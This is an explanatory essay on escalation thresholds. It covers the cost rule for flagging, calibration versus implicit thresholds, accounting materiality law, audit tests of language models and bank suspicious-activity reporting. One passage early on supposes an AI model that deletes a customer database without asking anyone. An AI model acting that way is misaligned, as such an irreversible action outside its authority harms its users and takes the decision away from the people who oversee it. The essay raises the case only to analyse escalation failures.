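# How AI systems judge what is significant enough to escalate

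## What an escalation threshold is and how to score one

To escalate a matter is to pass it to a person or body with more authority instead of handling it or letting it go. Parents do this when they call for medical advice about a feverish baby. Most fevers in small children pass at home within a few days, but a few are the first sign of a dangerous infection. In Britain, the NHS's *High temperature (fever) in children* advises parents to call 111 if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38C or more, or a baby of three to six months has 39C or more. Those temperatures are escalation thresholds. A parent who stays at home with a seriously ill baby has under-flagged, and the result is a miss. Calling about a cold is over-flagging, and the result is a false alarm, which takes up some of the nurse's (the receiver's) time that another caller needed.

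Auditors, bank compliance staff, hospital laboratories and regulators use escalation thresholds, many of them written down. AI systems now also decide what to escalate when they sort security alerts, advise patients or carry out tasks on a user's computer.

### Uncertainty and significance

People escalate when they don't know the answer, but also when they know it and the matter is too important to settle alone. A junior pharmacist who can't read a prescription asks a colleague out of uncertainty. If the prescription is legible but orders ten times the usual dose, the pharmacist calls the doctor because the stakes are high.

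OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists two separate triggers for handing control to a human. (An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through other software.) One trigger is repeated failure, such as when an agent still cannot work out what a customer wants after several tries. The other is a sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes action, such as a large refund, even if the conversation has gone smoothly.

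The two reasons lead to different rules. If a review serves only to resolve uncertainty, it is worthwhile only in a middle band of probabilities, as *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves for patient screening. Suppose a doctor's review counts as a loss of 1, a missed illness as 50 and a needless treatment as 10. If the chance of illness is below 2%, declaring the patient healthy has a lower expected loss than a review. If it is above 90%, treating the patient without a review does. Escalation for significance has no such upper limit, because the receiver most needs to see a matter that is 99% likely to be grave.

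A formula that combines severity and confidence can miss decisions that should be escalated. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) defines decision risk as severity multiplied by one minus confidence, so a grave task scores higher than a trivial one when a model is equally confident about both. But the score falls to zero as confidence rises, whatever the severity. It measures the danger of acting on a wrong answer, so it cannot identify a decision that someone else should make even when the model's answer is right. A system can therefore be good at escalating decisions it is unsure about and bad at escalating decisions that belong to someone else. For example, an assistant might ask for help with every ambiguous file name and then delete a customer database without asking anyone.

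### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a matter is significant, c the cost of one review by the receiver and m the cost of one miss. Escalating costs c whether or not the matter turns out to be significant. Letting it go costs m with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages p × m. Escalating is the cheaper choice when c < p × m, and dividing both sides by m gives the rule:

**escalate when p > c/m.**

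If a miss costs 50 times as much as a review (a cost ratio of 50), the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a 30% chance of containing a fault, which is worth reviewing if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

The reasoning is much older than its use in AI. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought it into medicine in 1975, when they asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* widens the definition to include referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is escalation in the sense used here. The standard derivation for automatic classifiers comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*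 (2001), which points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate. By the same logic, raising a flag can be the right decision even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the rule in another form, for an agent that has made a prediction and must either act on it or hand the case to a human. Here the event is the agent's own error, so the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/m. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. The paper proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate.

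*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which covers alert sorting in security operations centres, uses c/(c + m) instead. If a missed attack costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, this gives 1/11, or 9.09%, where c/m gives 10%. The results differ because c/(c + m) counts the cost of a review only when the alert is false. The two formulas agree if the cost of the review a missed attack would have needed is subtracted from m in c/(c + m). Elkan warned that measuring costs from different baselines, as happens here, can produce a table of penalties that contradicts itself, and he found such a table in a widely used dataset of German loan applicants.

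### How context moves the threshold

The same fact can deserve escalation in one setting and not in another because the decision depends on three quantities, and one of them, p, changes with context. *Prevalence of Invasive Bacterial Infection Among Febrile Infants* (Umana and Waterfield, 2025) studied 1,821 babies up to 90 days old who came to hospitals in the UK and Ireland with a temperature of 38°C or more. Among those aged 61 to 90 days, 0.4% of the babies who looked well had a bacterial infection of the blood or of the fluid around the brain, compared with 4.8% of those who looked unwell. At a cost ratio of 50, the threshold is 2%, so the same temperature would justify escalation for a baby who looked unwell but not for one who looked well. At a ratio of 1,000, it would justify escalation for both.

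The value of m depends on the stakes. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is honest and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%, but should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance exceeds about 4%.

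The burden of responding, c, matters as much. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy. In an organisation, c may be only the disruption of waking a specialist at three in the morning instead of asking at nine.

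This leaves open who should put numbers on c and m, and people weigh them differently. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the treatment threshold for a disease varies with the patient's condition and with how individual clinicians and patients weigh each risk, and there is no consensus on how to determine it.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 items pass through a filter and 100 of them are significant, a base rate of 1%. The filter flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10, so its sensitivity, the share of significant items that it escalates, is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless items, which is 495. The receiver gets 585 flags in total, so precision, the share of flags that deserved escalation, is 15.4%. If each review counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 50, the policies compare as follows.

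| Policy | Reviews | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Use the filter | 585 | 10 | 1,085 |
| Use the filter, but reviewers overlook half of the significant items flagged | 585 | 55 | 3,335 |
| Flag everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

More than five in six flags are false alarms, but the filter still saves nearly four-fifths of the cost of flagging nothing. Whether the filter is worth using depends on the cost ratio. It takes 585 reviews to catch 90 significant items, or 6.5 reviews for each, so flagging nothing costs less if a miss costs less than 6.5 reviews. Equivalently, the cost rule applied to the average flag requires the precision of 15.4% to exceed c/m. The 9,415 unflagged items contain 10 significant ones, so flagging everything has the lowest total cost once a miss costs more than about 940 reviews.

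The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 of the 10,000 items were significant, the same filter would raise about 509 flags, 9 of them correct. Its total cost would be about 559, compared with 500 for raising no flags, even though it would be no worse than before at telling items apart.

The third row of the table drops the assumption that the receiver reads every flag with full attention. Attention declines as the number of alerts grows, a problem well known in hospitals as alert fatigue. If reviewers overlook half of the 90 significant items they receive, the 45 extra misses raise the total to 3,335, and the cost ratio at which the filter becomes worthwhile doubles from 6.5 to 13. The figure of one half is an assumption, but the rarity of significant items can by itself cause many misses. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback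 reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A reviewer who overlooks half of what matters prevents only half of the loss, so the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead considers a fixed share r of reviewed items that are still wrong afterwards. A review is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds r + c/m, so sending more items to a careless reviewer can be worse than sending none. Where the receiver has time for only k cases, the best policy in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) is to send the k cases with the largest expected saving, or fewer if some of those would save nothing. These aren't always the cases most likely to be wrong, since an unlikely but severe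 error may rank above a likely but minor one.

### Why accuracy misleads

The filter in the example classifies 94.95% of items correctly. Flagging nothing classifies 99% correctly, and costs almost five times as much.

Meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts still had some value. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes on record (a sensitivity of 55%) with 100 warnings (a precision of 28%). By the cost rule, such warnings are worthwhile if an unannounced tornado costs more than about 3.6 times as much as responding to a warning, which seems very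 likely for people in its path. That same year the logician C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly, in Murphy's view, the first analysis of what a weather forecast is worth in money.

Sensitivity and precision are better guides than accuracy, but sensitivity is harder to measure. A receiver who has read all 585 flagged items knows the precision, but sensitivity also depends on how many significant items are among the 9,415 that nobody has read. An organisation that studies only its own alerts therefore learns almost nothing about misses. Even a random sample of 100 unflagged items has about a 90% chance of containing no significant item.

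### Calibration and threshold

The cost rule needs a probability and a threshold, and a system can get either one wrong. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events occur, so that about one in ten of the matters it rates at 10% turns out to be significant. But even a perfectly calibrated system will fail to escalate most of the significant matters if it escalates only above 50% when the cost rule sets the threshold at 2%. A system with the correct 2% threshold will still ignore a matter whose true probability is 3% if it rates that matter at 1.5%.

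The two faults can also cancel out. If a system halves every probability but escalates at 1%, its decisions are right at a cost ratio of 50. Correcting the probabilities without changing the threshold would then make the system worse. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that if the nominal threshold was right, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

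A count of hits and false alarms cannot separate these faults, so each property needs its own test. To test calibration, the tester groups cases by the probability the system gave them and counts how many in each group proved significant. To test the threshold, the tester supplies the probability and varies it to find where the system starts to escalate. That point is the implicit threshold, the one the system behaves as if it had. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated calibration and implicit threshold for eight language models and found the two largely independent. The ability to rank cases is a separate property. Elkan noted that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tends to rank cases correctly, and that when the ranking is correct, it is enough to find a working cut-off by trial.

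People show the same separation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which observers searched for targets such as weapons in baggage scans or tumours in medical images. When targets were rare, observers required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised shift of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change detectably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true effect is probably more modest. Still, training observers to recognise weapons better would make little sense as a remedy for misses caused by this shift.

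### The reference judgement

Every score so far depends on knowing which matters were truly significant. This reference judgement is often the weakest part of a test. Finley's came from about 800 reporting stations, which he considered too few for the territory, so a correct warning of a tornado that nobody saw counted as a false alarm. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score their models against recorded human decisions, such as which loan applications a lender approved and which online comments crowd-workers labelled toxic. A model that disagrees with the lender is therefore marked wrong, even when the lender rejected someone who would have repaid.

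The choice of grader can change a finding. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small language models follow a stated threshold for answering or declining a question, and used another language model to grade the replies. Two of the seven planned tests came out differently when a simple text-matching program did the grading. On 60 replies where the two graders disagreed, human-checked labels matched the language model 87% of the time and the program 10%. This kind of check is possible when questions have known answers, but experts may disagree about whether a transaction was suspicious or a symptom urgent.

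When significant items are rare, small errors in the reference labels can make a filter look much worse than it is. Suppose that in the worked example the experts wrongly label just 1% of the harmless items as significant. That adds 99 items to the 100 real ones, so a flawless filter would appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%. The experts' standard may also shift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by David Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out.

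### Bright-line rules and standards

The advice on feverish babies contains two sorts of threshold. The temperatures are bright-line rules, fixed in advance. The NHS also advises parents to call 111 if a child with a fever is "not their usual self and you're worried". That is a standard, which leaves the judgement to the person applying it. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a determinate legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts, and gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example. The corresponding standard would be a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

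Lawyers have long argued over whether rules or standards are better. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as a question of who has to work out the answer, and when. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for the people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them. In terms of the cost rule, whoever writes a bright line estimates p, c and m once, for a typical case, so that others don't have to. Under a standard, each person has to estimate them again for the case at hand, knowing more about that case but usually less about the base rate.

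A bright line is also much easier to test than a standard. A thermometer reading and a phone record are enough to check whether a parent followed the 38C rule, but checking whether a parent was worried enough requires a reference judgement. Even perfect compliance, though, does not show that the line is in the right place. Guidelines in the UK and Europe call for blood and urine tests in feverish babies up to 90 days old, while American guidance does not require them routinely after 60 days. Umana and Waterfield found nearly the same rate of serious infection on both sides of the American line, 2.8% at 29 to 60 days and 2.7% at 61 to 90, which favours the European rule. Yet only one of the 261 older babies who looked well had such an infection. For that group they recommend a standard instead of a bright line, with doctors tailoring their approach to the child and sharing the decision with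 the parents.

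## Materiality in accounting and securities law

American companies must not mislead investors about material facts, roughly those important enough to affect a sensible investor's decisions. Materiality is a matter of judgement, although many accountants also use a fixed threshold of 5%. The Australian Accounting Standards Board (2023) describes it as a "judgement filter" on all disclosures. Accounting standards do not apply to items too small to be material, and auditors give an opinion only on whether a company's accounts are fair in all material respects.

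### Who decides, and for whom

A company's managers first decide what is material, because they prepare the accounts. Their auditor, an outside accounting firm, has to approve the judgement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, may ask the managers to explain it, and a court may make the final decision if shareholders sue. All of them should judge on behalf of investors, who are the receivers here. Investors can't take part because they usually don't know there is a decision to make.

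When someone finds a material error in a company's published accounts, the company must restate them and file a notice warning investors not to rely on the old ones, as Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019) explain in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*. If the error is immaterial, the company may leave it alone, revise the past figures when they next appear (a revision), or put the whole correction into the current year's figures (a catch-up adjustment). Managers have a reason to treat material errors as immaterial, because doing so spares them the bad publicity of a restatement.

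### The reasonable investor and the total mix

The main legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and proposed to acquire the rest in exchange for its own securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

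The Supreme Court found that threshold too low. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think the fact important when deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the fact would have carried real weight in the decision, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The Court restated the test as whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

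The justices chose the higher threshold because, if companies were liable for omitting trivial facts, frightened managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". This is the same over-flagging problem that causes alert fatigue in nurses. But the Court also thought that when it was unclear how critical a fact was, judges should decide in the shareholders' favour, partly because managers control what the statement contains.

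Under the total mix standard, a fact's significance depends on what the receiver already knows. TSC's shareholders had read that National owned 34% of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors, so the Court did not think it obvious that the chairman's identity mattered. If the statement had omitted both facts, the Court would have called it misleading without a trial. A filter that scores each fact on its own would give the chairman's identity the same score in both cases.

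Another omission concerned the value of the offer. National was paying partly in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Their market price was $5.25, but TSC's bankers had valued them at $3.50 because National was about to issue many more. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's ordinary shares from 22% to 2%. TSC and National replied that the share price had already risen in response to the offer. Using prices from a month earlier, they put the premium at 14%, even with the warrants at $3.50. The Supreme Court left the question for trial, ruling that a judge may declare an omission material without a trial only when reasonable people could not disagree about its importance.

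### Probability and magnitude

The facts in *TSC* were already settled when the shareholders voted, but materiality is harder to judge when an event may never happen. Basic Incorporated began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and in December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

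In *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on a price and structure. The justices accepted that such a rule would be easier to follow than a standard, but thought that any test based on a single event was bound to include too much or too little. They dismissed the argument that news of tentative talks would mislead investors, quoting another court's remark that it treats investors as "nitwits". They also disagreed with the appeals court's view that denying the talks made them material, because a statement can be false and still concern something unimportant.

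The Court instead adopted a test from a 1968 case about the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur. The test weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations are evidence of probability. Magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion by Judge Henry Friendly, who called a takeover the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". Takeover talks can therefore become material early, even though most fail.

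Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $30, and a buyer is discussing an offer of $45 a share. The company is also about to sign a supply contract that would add $0.30 to the value of each share.

| Event | Chance | Gain per share if it happens | Expected gain per share | Share of current price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, first talks | 10% | $15.00 | $1.50 | 5% |
| Takeover, price agreed | 80% | $15.00 | $12.00 | 40% |
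| Supply contract | 90% | $0.30 | $0.27 | 0.9% |

The unlikely takeover matters more than five times as much as the almost certain contract. Under the rule Basic wanted, the company could have denied the talks until they were worth 40% of the share price. If the threshold were 5% of the share price, the takeover would become material at a probability of 10%, but the contract would be immaterial even if it were certain. As with the cost rule, the probability needed for materiality falls as the stakes rise.

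The same talks can be immaterial to the buyer's shareholders. If the buyer is worth $30 billion, the entire $150 million premium is 0.5% of its value.

The justices spoke of "balancing" an event's probability and magnitude, but they did not multiply the two or set a cut-off, and they left the result to the facts of each case. They also did not decide when a company must announce merger talks. They rejected the bright-line rule Basic wanted because the company had denied the talks, and the case concerned only whether those denials were materially false. Under a more recent SEC rule, materiality also determines when companies must report a cyberattack.

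### The 5% rule of thumb

Accounting errors can be measured in money, which makes a percentage threshold attractive. By a common rule of thumb, an error below 5%, usually of the company's earnings, is immaterial unless the circumstances are especially bad, such as theft by senior managers. Acito and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the eight largest audit firms' policy manuals, which found that six of the firms expect, suggest or require auditors to use 5% of income before taxes.

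The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) advises companies and auditors not to treat errors as immaterial solely because they fall below a percentage threshold, such as 5%. It is staff guidance and lacks the force of a formal SEC rule. In its example, a company's errors together overstate net income by 4%. The staff accepted that a percentage can support a "preliminary assumption" that such errors are immaterial, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In 1980 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting standards, had likewise declined to set a general percentage because it thought only people with all the facts could make the judgement.

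The staff listed nine considerations that could make a small error material:

- whether the item is capable of precise measurement, or how imprecise the estimate is
- whether the error hides a change in earnings or another trend
- whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts
- whether it turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss
- whether it concerns a part of the business that the company has presented as important
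- whether it affects compliance with regulations
- whether it affects compliance with a loan agreement or another contract
- whether it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction

Several of these factors involve a threshold that matters to someone, such as zero profit, an analyst's forecast or the limit in a loan agreement. A small error is important if it moves a figure across such a threshold. Materiality also depends on how precisely a figure can be measured. A company can usually say exactly what it owes its suppliers but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost, so an error that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may be material in the amount owed to suppliers.

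Companies must consider errors individually and together. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but the accounts may still be materially misleading about revenue. Small errors that recur for several years can add up to a material one.

The SEC staff reasoned that managers who falsify a figure presumably expect investors to care about it, so intent is evidence of materiality. Managers who know that the threshold is 5% also know how far they can misstate a figure without crossing it. The staff believed that investors would want to know if a company had adjusted its earnings by just under that amount.

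The threshold for reporting within the company is lower. An auditor who discovers an illegal act must inform management and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This applies even if the act has no material effect on the accounts. Since deliberately recording a false figure can be illegal even when the amount is immaterial, the auditor may have to tell the committee about a false figure that investors never hear about. An extra report is a much smaller burden on a few directors than it would be on the investing public.

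### A 3% error that hides a missed forecast

Suppose a company with 100 million shares has a true net income of $100 million, or $1.00 a share, and analysts had forecast $1.03. The company records a sale in December that belongs in January, which adds $3 million to its after-tax income. It therefore reports $1.03 a share and appears to have met the forecast.

The overstatement is 3% of income, so someone using only the 5% rule would treat it as immaterial. Under the bulletin, the missed forecast counts heavily against the company. So does the precision of the item, because the date of a sale is a matter of record. If the company earned $1.01 a share the year before, the error also turns a 1% fall into a 2% rise. If managers receive a bonus for reaching $1.02, the error raises their pay. If the shares have dropped sharply whenever the company missed a forecast, the SEC staff would want the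 company to consider that too.

Together these make a strong case that the error is material. The case isn't conclusive, because the bulletin doesn't assign weights to the factors, and the company could still argue that three cents a share would not have influenced a reasonable investor.

Changing one detail can weaken or strengthen the case that the error is material. If analysts had forecast only $0.95, both the true and the reported figures would have beaten the forecast, and the strongest reason for calling the error material would disappear. If the $3 million came from an estimate of unpaid bills that could reasonably have been $10 million higher or lower, the company could no longer be faulted for misstating an amount it could measure precisely. If the finance director had moved the sale on purpose, the case would be stronger. The error is 3% in every version, so applying the rule of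 thumb would produce the same result each time.

### What auditors and managers do

Auditors need a materiality figure before they have found any errors, because it determines how closely they look. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* examines the amounts that audit firms reported to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, during inspections. Earlier research had mostly inferred these amounts from company disclosures or the firms' manuals. The amounts reflected a mixture of income, revenue and assets, rather than simply 5% of income before taxes, and the weight of each depended partly on how well the client was doing. Acito and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, report that the amounts varied considerably around that 5% figure.

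To compare different kinds of clients, the researchers worked out a normal range for each audit's materiality threshold and located the auditor's actual threshold within it. A threshold near the top of the range is looser because it lets larger errors pass. Looser thresholds were associated with fewer hours of audit work, lower fees, smaller proposed corrections and, in extreme cases, more restatements later. These are correlations, so some other feature of the companies may explain part of the pattern. But we would expect the same pattern if high thresholds led auditors to search less thoroughly and miss errors that mattered.

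Acito and colleagues studied how managers explained treating accounting errors as immaterial. They started with 2,748 such errors that American companies had disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked for an explanation of 116 of them, and the researchers could read the correspondence in 108 cases.

In half of the explanations, the error had distorted the earnings of at least one period by 23.7% or more, and in three-quarters by at least 7.9%. The managers generally admitted this. For example, the food company Sara Lee corrected $12 million of errors in 2009. In its 13-page reply to the SEC, it acknowledged that the effect on net income exceeded 5% in several periods, but concluded that the errors would not have influenced a reasonable reader. The SEC appears to have been satisfied, since it asked nothing further.

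Managers often argued that earnings had been unusually low that period, which can be a fair point. If a company normally earns $20 million a quarter but made only $1 million in the last one, an error of $100,000 is 10% of that quarter's earnings but 0.5% of a normal quarter's. Unusually low earnings accounted for about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. However, when the researchers compared the supposedly low figures with those of other periods, 17% to 26% of the claims looked doubtful, and the SEC challenged none of them.

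Managers mentioned all nine qualitative factors in 52% of the explanations and none in 10%. In about 40%, they conceded that at least one factor pointed towards materiality but still concluded that the error was immaterial. The SEC challenged about 16% of the explanations, more often when managers had made such a concession. It explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases.

The SEC staff wrote the bulletin to stop companies from dismissing small errors that mattered. In these letters, managers mostly used context to explain why large errors did not matter. A standard based on all the circumstances allows context to be used either way, but the managers were judging their own mistakes and had reason to avoid a restatement.

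The 108 cases are not typical. The SEC tended to ask about larger errors, and companies may have improved their reasoning after it asked. More importantly, managers had called every error in the study immaterial, so the study cannot show how often they treat a 10% error as material. The full set of 2,748 gives some idea of how common large errors are outside the SEC's selection. When companies put the correction into the current year, the correction exceeded 5% of earnings in 12.6% of those years. When they revised earlier years, it exceeded 5% in 25.9% of the revised years. Auditors may be more lenient about past years.

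### What users consider material

Materiality depends on what matters to users of the accounts, so researchers can check auditors' judgments by asking users. In *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments*, Marcus Doxey and Chez Sealy describe an experiment in which both groups rated financial disclosures and disclosures about a company's environmental and social record. Users rated every kind of disclosure as more material than auditors did. The gap was wider for environmental and social disclosures than for financial ones, and wider for good news than for bad.

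Doxey and Sealy conclude that auditors may be dismissing errors that matter to users. That is plausible, but people who rate a disclosure as important do not have to read the longer report their standard would produce. Auditors have more reason to consider the problem of excessive disclosure, which worried the Supreme Court in *TSC*, and this may explain some of the gap between their judgments and those of users.

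Auditors also rated a disclosure as less material when it was due for only a limited check than when it was due for a full audit, while users did not. The auditors' distinction is harder to defend, because the work needed to verify a fact does not affect how much it matters to an investor.

It is less clear how investors view the thresholds themselves. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) noted that there was little research on how users evaluate the materiality levels that auditors choose. They ran an experiment with 246 professional investors on whether audit reports should disclose those levels.

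### Whose verdict should a model learn?

Training or scoring a model on materiality requires a reference judgement, and these studies suggest that the result would depend on who makes that judgement. Suppose auditors would call 10 of 100 errors material, and users would call 20 material, including the same 10. A model that matched the users perfectly would have a precision of 50% when scored against the auditors, and one that matched the auditors perfectly would have a sensitivity of 50% when scored against the users, in both cases because the two groups disagree and not because the model is at fault.

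Company records are an even riskier source of labels. Managers have a stake in what counts as material, and those in the study by Acito and colleagues always concluded that the issue was immaterial, so a model trained on their explanations might learn to call everything immaterial. The SEC's failure to object is weak evidence that an explanation was right, because the agency let every doubtful claim about low earnings pass. Court rulings carry more authority, but they cover only disputes that someone thought worth litigating.

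The legal test offers a partial solution. Judges may decide materiality without a trial only where reasonable people could not disagree, and a tester could similarly separate clear cases from disputed ones. Each clear case would have a single correct answer. For each disputed case, the tester could record the share of experts in each group who called the error material and compare it with the model's stated probability.

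Researchers at the Mike Cottrell College of Business used ChatGPT and other software to model a "reasonable investor". They prompted ChatGPT with the auditing profession's definition of a reasonable user and Warren Buffett's approach to investing. This could help auditors notice concerns they had overlooked. But using the simulated investor's judgements as the standard for evaluating another language model would be circular, because the two could agree by making the same mistakes.

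### Tests of language models

Assessing whether an error is material involves choosing a benchmark figure, calculating the error as a percentage of it, and weighing qualitative factors. A spreadsheet can do the calculation. Published tests of language models cover calculation, the choice of benchmark figure, and the detection of errors or fraud, but none appears to test separately how models weigh qualitative factors.

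In a small trial for *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, Helen Pierpoint gave three chatbots the accounts of a fictional luxury retailer and asked them to assess its risks and set materiality figures. None of the three rounded all the year-on-year percentage changes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 set materiality at 5% of profit before tax, which gave the lowest figure. Microsoft's Copilot used 0.75% of revenue, with the stated reason that revenue was harder to manipulate than profit. But it did not list the recording of revenue as a risk, although auditing standards presume that it carries a risk of fraud.

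The chatbots in the trial had to use some qualitative judgement to set performance materiality, a figure lower than overall materiality that leaves room for errors the auditor fails to find. Most of the British firms in a 2017 review set it between 50% of overall materiality for risky clients and 75% for safe ones. One chatbot chose 75% because the client had a long relationship with its auditor, but it overlooked a new finance director and high turnover of finance staff, both of which might indicate weak controls.

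ICAEW took the differences between the chatbots as evidence that human judgement is still necessary. But human auditors' figures vary too, so the differences alone don't show that the chatbots were worse. The trial also covered only one invented company, and much stronger models have appeared since.

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could find and correct errors in financial tables, but not whether they could judge which errors were worth correcting. The models rarely flagged error-free tables. They were much weaker at identifying the type and location of an error and at revising the table, and did even worse when a table contained several errors.

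*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test that used documents from 84 SEC enforcement cases. In one task, models read a passage from a company's report and judged whether it would mislead investors. All 294 passages were misleading. GPT-5.5 identified 4.1% of them, and the best of the eight models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, identified 24.5%.

These sensitivities are very low but difficult to interpret. The models saw only the passage, while the people who labelled it also knew what the enforcement case had revealed. A claim that sales rose because of customer demand may look ordinary until someone discovers that the company booked the sales early. The task also contained no honest passages, so a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%. The same flaw affects another task, in which models also saw corrected accounts and judged whether management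 had explained its results truthfully. All 34 explanations in that task were misleading, and five of the eight models scored 100%.

In a third task, models read a description of the misconduct and assigned it to one of five types. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52.2% correct, while always choosing the most common type would have scored 37.3%. The task tests knowledge of how frauds work but not judgments of materiality, since Liu and colleagues had selected cases serious enough for the SEC to pursue.

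A direct test of qualitative judgement could use vignettes like the 3% error above. The tester would state the percentage, so that the model's arithmetic could not affect the result, and change only the forecast, how precisely the item can be measured or the reason for the error. A model that gave the same answer every time would be applying the 5% rule, whatever explanation it gave. The test would also need errors above 5% that experts agree are immaterial, because otherwise a model could do well by calling everything material.

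## Banks' reports of suspicious activity

Unlike company managers, who have a reason to flag too few of their own accounting errors, American banks have a reason to flag their customers too often. They must report transactions that may involve crime, and the government fines them for failing to file reports but not for filing useless ones. Banks and other financial businesses now file more than four million reports a year, and the authorities have begun trying to cut the least useful.

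### The duty to report

Banks send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, covers transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It must also file if a transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank has looked into it and found no reasonable explanation. A bank that overlooked clear signs can still be at fault, because having reason to suspect is enough.

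The dollar threshold for reporting depends on the business and the offence. Money services businesses, such as firms that wire cash abroad, must report suspicious activity of $2,000 or more, according to the eCFR. Casinos, stockbrokers and insurers must also file reports. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the FFIEC, a council of bank regulators, states that a bank must report crimes by insiders whatever the amount. For other crimes, the threshold is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it can't.

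The bank has 30 days to file a report after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it needs longer to identify a suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, it must also call the police. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. A bank that raises a false alarm therefore loses little more than staff time, which FinCEN has estimated at half an hour to three hours per report.

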